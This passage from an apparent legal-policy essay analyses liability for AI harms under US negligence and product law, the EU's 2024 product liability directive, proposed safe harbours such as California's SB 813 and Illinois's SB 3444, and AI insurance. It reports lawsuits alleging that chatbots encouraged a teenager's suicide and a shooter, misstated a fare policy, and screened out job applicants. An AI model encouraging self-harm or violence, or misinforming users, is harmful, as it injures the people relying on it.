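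A sentence in a frontier AI framework is much less likely to create such a duty. Courts have traditionally wanted the defendant to have started the work as well as promised it, and they read the scope of an undertaking narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched silicone for the manufacturer, Dow Corning. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe. Similarly, an AI company that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons has not undertaken to protect a user from a delusion.

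Private bodies that write standards for others can also owe a duty of care. William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984, when the American Association of Blood Banks was still advising against a screening test that might have caught the infected blood. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed him a duty of care and upheld a verdict against it. The association had great influence over blood banks and regulators, which commonly followed its standards. The decision therefore poses little risk to a start-up that publishes an AI safety standard nobody uses, but more to a body whose standard becomes the industry norm. Courts elsewhere have often protected trade associations from such liability, so *Snyder* is not a general rule.

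### Do published commitments already have legal force?

Kierans and colleagues claim that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". They reason that courts consider reasonable practice, not just common practice, so a document such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework can matter without a statute behind it. If that is right, critics are wrong to call voluntary commitments unenforceable. The claim depends on five premises when a victim uses it against a developer.

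1. *Courts judge care by what is reasonable, even if nobody does it.* This is correct, and *The T.J. Hooper* is good authority for it. But Hand did not enforce anybody's standard in that case. A judge who is free to demand more than custom is just as free to ignore a published framework.

2. *The standard shows what reasonable practice is.* This depends on the text. It is hard to prove that a developer fell short of NIST's framework, which has no pass mark. A company's own framework may be more definite, but it is evidence of one company's view.

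3. *The developer owed this victim a duty.* That is easier to show when a product injures its user than when the user attacks somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees, OpenAI's safety standards will not matter to the negligence claim. Kierans and colleagues would prefer the approach they describe in nuclear law, where an operator with inadequate security is responsible for harm that third parties cause.

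4. *Breaking the commitment caused the injury.* Victims will often fail here. In their October suits, eight states use an unfulfilled OpenAI pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research as evidence that the company put up a façade of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. That may help to prove deception. In a negligence case, a family would have to show that the missing research would probably have prevented one particular death.

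5. *The victim suffered harm that the law compensates.* A company that breaks its framework without hurting anyone owes no damages for negligence, however reckless it was.

The first premise is sound, and the others hold only in some cases. Kierans and colleagues also use the weaker phrase "potential legal weight", which is accurate. A published commitment can help a victim win a claim after an injury, but it usually gives nobody the power to make the developer keep its promise beforehand, which is what most people would understand by legal force.

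### Product liability in the United States

Under American product liability law, victims often don't have to prove carelessness. The law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted copy of the software. A design defect makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings, which in practice is much like negligence.

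Liability disputes over AI are mainly about design. In California, a victim can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the victim can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second route suits AI cases because the company knows far more than the victim about the alternatives it rejected.

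Product liability law developed for physical goods, and American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed this distinction. The distinction could be difficult to apply, since a chatbot's design affects users mainly through what it tells them.

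Following a standard does not by itself defeat a design claim, which depends on whether the product was too dangerous. A standard can also hurt the developer if it describes a safeguard that the product lacks. If Example AI describes a pharmacist check in its standard but sells the assistant without one, the victim can cite the check as a safer design that the company had already worked out.

Strict liability usually applies only to businesses that make or sell the product. Most American courts see a hospital that treats patients with an AI tool as providing a service, so a patient normally has to prove that the hospital was careless.

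### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems as also covered. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older commentary may be a day out, because the original text applied the rules after 9 December and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this in May to after 8 December. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the old rules from 1985.

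Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. If hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant, the directive provides no compensation and the applicant must rely on other laws.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it keeps learning after sale. A self-issued standard could therefore count against the developer that wrote it. For example, a developer that advertises that its assistant "blocks every dangerous dose" has probably raised the level of safety that patients are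 entitled to expect.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier, partly by giving victims access to evidence. A victim who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also order the developer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, which could matter a great deal if it includes millions of lines of logs.

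Second, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court also presumes the causal link. If a victim faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the court presumes it once the victim shows that it is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

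A developer that breaks only its own standard does not trigger the presumption about safety requirements, because that standard isn't mandatory. Ignoring a harmonised standard such as EN 18286 doesn't trigger it either. Breaking the AI Act's high-risk duties would, but those duties don't apply yet, so the presumption will help people harmed by AI less at first. The dosing assistant is an exception, because medical device law already applies to it. Until the high-risk duties apply, the disclosure rule may be more useful, since a developer's internal test records could show that its product performed much worse than the developer promised in its published standard.

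#### Updates and modifications

A developer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. It can't use that defence if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can seldom claim that the model had left its control.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The directive uses the test for a substantial modification in product safety law where there is one, as there is in the AI Act for high-risk systems. Otherwise the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create a hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk. A start-up that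 sells a fine-tuned chatbot could meet that test with very little computing power. It would avoid liability if it could prove that the harm came from a defect in a part of the product its changes did not affect.

The hospital that deletes the pharmacist check from its system prompt is harder to classify. If the developer authorised the deletion, the modification was within the developer's control and the developer stays liable. If the developer did not authorise it, the hospital may have become a manufacturer. The hospital could argue that it has not, because the directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product that is not yet on the market, and the assistant was already on the market when the hospital changed it. A court might answer that the modified assistant is a new product, which seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

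#### The law that the EU dropped

Most deployers are not manufacturers, so a patient who sues a hospital will usually have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

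The proposal would not have turned company policies into law either, because its definition of a duty of care, which Kierans and colleagues quote, covered only standards of conduct "set by national or Union law". Now that the proposal has been withdrawn, a patient suing the developer of a defective assistant gets the new presumptions, but a patient suing the hospital that misused it must rely on the rules of the country where the case is heard.

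### Cases against a deployer, a supplier and a developer

#### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

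In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

The case against Air Canada is closed. A small-claims tribunal decided it, so the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the result is sensible because Air Canada chose to let a chatbot answer questions about fares and was in the best position to check the answers. The chatbot's supplier was not a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether the airline could recover the money from it.

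#### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He alleges that they rejected him every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday argued that it was not doing the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that employers had handed part of the hiring decision to Workday, making it their agent under federal discrimination law.

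This is a discrimination case, so Mobley does not need to prove negligence or a defective product. It matters here because a supplier could be directly liable for what its software does when customers use it. The claim could also be much larger than one against a single employer. About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools over the relevant period, according to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

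The case is still pending, and no court appears to have decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. She also held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but the claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

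Workday denies wrongdoing and says it rigorously tests its products under its own Responsible AI program. Those tests may become important evidence, but passing them would not end the case. Sellers reports Stanford research showing that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit on its overall figures and still systematically screen out some applicants. American regulators also hold employers responsible for bias in tools they buy, so a claim against Workday does not free its customers from liability.

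#### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversations and that OpenAI rushed the model, GPT-4o, to market. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

The Raines rely partly on OpenAI's published policies. Their amended complaint of October 2025 cites changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models, including the Model Spec, a public document on how the models should behave. They allege that OpenAI at first told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, then in May 2024 told it to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 moved suicide from the topics it must refuse to those it should handle with care.

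Part of the Raines' complaint is that the policy itself was dangerous. If a jury agrees, OpenAI can't defend itself by showing that ChatGPT followed the policy. The earlier version of the policy helps the family because it suggests that OpenAI had a more cautious alternative. OpenAI could reply that abruptly refusing to talk to someone in distress can also do harm, so the change was a reasonable judgement. A court will need expert evidence to decide that, not just the wording of the Model Spec.

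OpenAI denies causing the death. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the terms of use by getting around the safeguards. These arguments concern causation and the user's share of the fault, if any.

The case has not reached trial. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with eleven others, a move OpenAI supported and the family opposed. His order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), also paused the cases until they had a coordinating judge. The petition that led to the order complained of features such as human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and a memory that stores intimate details. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology.

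In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the lawyers who will lead for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. The coordinated litigation had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families who were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

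In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. A separate state case concerns the killing. OpenAI failed to get the federal case paused. In April Judge Richard Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT.

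### Who pays when one company can't

Courts often find both the developer and the deployer at fault. Suppose a small clinic uses a dosing assistant without the supervision its instructions require, and the assistant has a flaw that the developer should have found. A patient suffers losses of $10 million. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the clinic and 40% to the developer. The developer is rich, but the clinic can pay only $1 million.

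Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $4 million, and the clinic owes $6 million but can pay only $1 million. Under joint liability, usually called joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from either defendant, so the developer has to cover what the clinic can't pay.

| | Several liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic pays | $1 million | $1 million |
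| Developer pays | $4 million | $9 million |
| Patient recovers | $5 million | $10 million |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | $5 million | None |

Under several liability, the patient, who did nothing wrong, bears the $5 million that the clinic can't pay. Joint liability shifts that loss to the developer, which was at fault but then pays more than twice its share. The developer may sue the clinic for the extra $5 million, but the clinic has no money left.

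American states differ on which rule they use, and some mix them. In a California negligence case, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but only severally liable for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. If $7 million of the patient's loss is economic and $3 million is non-economic, the developer owes up to $7 million plus 40% of $3 million, or $8.2 million. The patient would recover between $8.2 million and $9.2 million, depending on how the clinic's $1 million is divided between the economic and non-economic losses.

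Companies liable under the EU directive for the same damage are jointly liable, and a developer's liability does not shrink because a third party contributed to the harm. The patient could therefore claim the full loss from the developer of a defective assistant, even though the clinic was mostly to blame and is liable only under national law. But the patient's own carelessness can reduce the award.

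#### Why the cap doesn't bind the patient

Suppose the contract between the developer and the clinic limits the developer's liability to $200,000. The patient never signed it, and the clinic could not waive the patient's rights, so the developer still owes the patient $4 million under several liability or up to $10 million under joint liability.

The cap can still affect which company bears the loss. If the clinic in the example could instead afford to pay the patient the full $10 million, and did so under joint liability, it could recover the developer's 40% share, or $4 million, in the absence of a cap. If the cap covers that kind of claim, the clinic recovers only $200,000 and bears $9.8 million, so by signing the contract it is in effect insuring the developer against the developer's own mistakes. The patient receives $10 million either way.

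Companies can also shift losses with an indemnity, a promise by one to pay the other's liabilities. If the clinic had agreed to indemnify the developer for everything, the developer would still have to pay the patient first and then try to collect from a clinic with $1 million or less. An indemnity is worth no more than the company that gave it can pay, so careful businesses also ask for proof of insurance.

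The rules differ if the injured person agreed to the limit, as users do when they accept a chatbot's terms of service. American courts sometimes enforce such terms, but they are reluctant to do so for serious injuries or gross negligence. The EU directive forbids contracts from limiting or excluding a company's liability to the injured person. It lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software firm whose component it uses, but the injured person can still sue both companies.

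## Whether following a standard should limit liability

Unlike a contract between a developer and a clinic, a statute can take away an injured patient's claim. Since 2025, American legislators have considered several safe harbours that would protect an AI company from some or all liability if it followed a safety standard. Most of the proposed protection against injured people's claims has not become law.

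### Four legal effects

Suppose the dosing assistant injures a child, although its developer followed a safety standard. The law could give that fact any of four effects.

| Effect of compliance | What the family must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The usual elements of the claim; the jury never hears about the standard | Strict product liability cases in Pennsylvania |
| Evidence of care | That the developer was careless, though the jury may count compliance in its favour | Most American negligence cases |
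| Rebuttable presumption of care | The same, but the court assumes that the developer was careful until the family produces evidence against it | California's SB 813, as amended in spring 2025 |
| Immunity | Something worse than carelessness, such as intent, if the law makes any exception | Illinois's SB 3444, as proposed |

In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a man who fell through a scaffold, even though the jury had not heard that the scaffold met industry standards. A strict liability claim concerns the product's safety, so the maker's diligence is irrelevant.

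A presumption of care gives a developer less protection than it might seem to, because the family in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption mainly helps the developer when the family has little evidence, because a judge may then end the case before trial. It would probably not affect a claim that the assistant's design was defective. The EU's presumption of conformity is different because it concerns a company's duties to regulators, not damages.

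### California's abandoned presumption

California will approve AI verifiers under SB 813. An early version of the bill, from March 2025, would have given a company a complete defence to injury and property claims if a private certifier had approved the AI model or application and the certificate was valid when the injury happened. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this protection as "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. Such a company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because evidence that it knew about them might help someone prove intent.

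Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, opposed the defence as unnecessary. It argued that a company could already tell a court it had followed a good standard, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because a certifier had set a bad standard. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two other groups pointed out that the defence would still apply even if the state had already moved to revoke the certifier's approval.

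Business groups opposed the bill too, but objected mostly to the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined, and thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to use existing standards bodies such as ISO.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption. The new wording, given in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), protected only developers. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care, but the victim could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. An expert's testimony that the developer had skipped an obvious test might have been enough. The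 bill stalled anyway when the committee held it on 23 May, according to Plural Policy (2025).

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, still hoped to offer companies some legal protection. That autumn, its co-founder Andrew Freedman said a revised bill would change the type of protection, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported. But the January 2026 text dropped the presumption, as the successive versions on CalMatters show, and did not replace it.

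McNerney appears to have given no public reason, but the change in the bill's opponents may be a clue. The consumer groups still opposed it in January, but by July only business groups did, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The July amendments added the clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm, which is roughly how California courts would have treated an audit anyway. Under the final Act, available on CalMatters, failing to meet one of its standards also does not create liability by itself.

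### Other laws and proposals

Some measures that lawyers call safe harbours do nothing to an injured person's claim.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the company must do | Effect on an injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Discover its own violation, for example by internal review while following NIST's guidance | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nothing tied to a safety standard | Divides fault in discrimination cases |
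| Federal RISE Act | Introduced June 2025; apparently still in committee | Publish documentation of its model and keep it current | Immunity for many errors when a professional uses the AI |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to the Senate's assignments committee in May 2026 | Publish its own safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | Immunity for the largest disasters, unless intentional or reckless |

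The Texas law bans certain uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm, mostly when the company intends the harm. It gives a company a defence if it follows NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework, and discovers the violation through its own internal review. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, describes the defence more broadly, treating substantial compliance with the NIST profile as enough by itself. Either way, the defence applies only against the state's attorney general, who alone enforces the law, so it wouldn't help the assistant's developer in a lawsuit by the child's family.

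Colorado has moved away from rewarding compliance. Its 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, presumed they had done so if they met the law's other requirements, and included a defence linked to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature replaced that law before it took effect. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) explains that the new law has no duty of reasonable care, so a presumption of care would serve no purpose. Courts will instead divide fault for discrimination between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. A developer is not liable when a customer uses its system for a purpose the developer neither marketed nor agreed to, and neither company can pass the cost of its own discrimination on to the other.

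Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, the model's design specifications and its known failure modes, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. This is better than unconditional protection, because the doctor gets useful information and remains liable for careless treatment. But if the AI has a flaw that a careful developer would have found and a careful doctor could not, a patient it harms may have nobody to sue.

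Illinois's bill went furthest in limiting liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would block negligence suits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that acts without meaningful human involvement. Victims of a model's carelessly designed safeguards could therefore sue for negligence if 99 people were seriously injured, but not if 100 were.

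OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual test for highly dangerous activities, for which the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind. The bill never left committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and legislators instead passed the law with mandatory outside audits.

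Some recent proposals in Congress would increase liability. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties sue the companies that build AI, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Another group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

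### The argument for protection

Supporters of safe harbours argue that a company that follows a safety standard should have some protection from liability. They reason that the law on AI injuries is uncertain, that this uncertainty keeps useful products off the market, and that safety standards identify what a careful company would do. *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued that SB 813 would give AI developers more predictability without burdening them with frivolous lawsuits.

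The law is uncertain, since American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. But victims face the same uncertainty with much less money, and courts can resolve it only by deciding cases that a safe harbour might prevent. Supporters of a safe harbour can answer that many cases settle before a ruling, as the one against Character.AI did, so companies may wait years for one.

There is less evidence that uncertainty deters useful products. OpenAI has kept releasing models while dozens of lawsuits accumulate against it. Uncertainty could have a stronger effect on small developers, for example by deterring one from launching a medical tool, but products that never launch are hard to count. Liability has driven companies out of other markets. In 1984, as lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine multiplied, two of its three American suppliers stopped selling it. Congress responded in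 1986 by limiting lawsuits over childhood vaccines, but it also set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured children without proof of fault. The AI safe harbours offer companies similar relief without such a fund.

Whether following a standard shows reasonable care depends on the standard. *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can be careless, and AI tests can become too easy within months. A supporter of limiting liability could reply that specialists who regularly update a standard will judge an AI model better than a jury with no experience of one. That is a good reason to let the jury hear about the standard. It is also a reason to presume that a developer who followed the standard took reasonable care, if the standard is current and addresses the danger that caused the injury, since a victim can still show where it fell short.

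Even a good standard doesn't justify immunity for developers who follow it. Suppose that, after certification, a developer learns of a $50,000 test that would prevent $200,000 in expected injuries. If the developer is liable for carelessness, running the test is cheaper than paying for the injuries. With immunity, the developer saves $50,000 by skipping the test, and its customers' patients bear the expected injuries.

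Supporters' best reply is that companies won't volunteer for certification without a reward. After the presumption was removed from SB 813, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). But Freedman told Axios that AI safety certifiers will emerge whatever legislators do, which suggests that customer demand may be a sufficient reward. California will test this once it approves its first verifiers, because hiring one will give a developer little legal advantage.

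### When the company wrote the standard

The argument is much weaker when the protected company wrote the standard, because a company's own document is poor evidence of what reasonable care requires. With immunity, the company would also benefit from setting a weak standard. Under SB 3444, Example AI could have published its virus test with the limit of 90 correct answers, followed it and released the model that scored 82. If someone then used the model to make a weapon that killed 200 people, the families would have had to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. With a limit of 60, the company would have had to hold the model back and would have had no better protection in court.

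The bill also required a developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. Under a literal reading, a company could have stopped monitoring for misuse the day after release and kept its immunity. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in return for such a weak requirement.

American law gives medical device makers more protection from lawsuits when outside review is more rigorous. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared because it resembled older devices, a process that took about 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most state-law claims over a catheter that had gone through full approval, which averaged about 1,200 hours and required the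 agency to weigh the device's safety. Texas likewise presumes that a product maker is not liable if it met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. The victim can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld information from the government.

By the same reasoning, a company that follows its own framework should be able to present its compliance to the jury as evidence, but it should get no presumption in its favor or other legal protection. Some self-issued standards are stricter than anything an official body has written, and a jury can give a company credit for that. A presumption would be easier to defend for a standard that outsiders wrote and an independent body checked, but no test for frontier AI yet resembles the 1,200-hour review.

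### What insurers can do instead

Insurers can reward careful companies without taking anything from victims. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million injury. An insurer must charge at least $100,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If better monitoring halves the risk, the insurer can lower the premium by up to $50,000, which is more than the cost of a $30,000 audit to confirm that the monitoring is in place. Victims can still sue, and they are more likely to be paid if they win because the developer is insured.

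An insurer can also refuse cover until a company takes a precaution. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a login check beyond the password. Insurers have a direct reason to choose precautions that work because they pay when the precautions fail.

Much of the insurance industry's response so far has been to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general business policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. An exclusion might persuade a clinic to drop a risky tool, but if the clinic keeps using it, the clinic may be unable to compensate an injured patient.

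A few specialist insurers have taken the opposite approach. Munich Re has covered the performance of some AI products since 2018. The Canadian company Armilla launched policies in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. It tests a model first, and the policy can pay out if performance later drops well below the tested level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with outside audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is also self-issued, but the insurers behind the policies lose money if it is too lenient, as the backers of Underwriters Laboratories did in the 1890s. None of these companies appears to have published enough claims data to show whether its tests reduce harm.

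Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, and one faulty update to a popular model could injure the customers of thousands of policyholders on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage at which SB 3444 would have applied.

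The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much American nuclear reactor operators can owe after an accident, but requires them to have money ready for victims. Operators now carry $500 million of insurance for each large reactor. If that runs out, all the operators must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. SB 3444, by contrast, would have removed developers' liability for most AI disasters without requiring any insurance.
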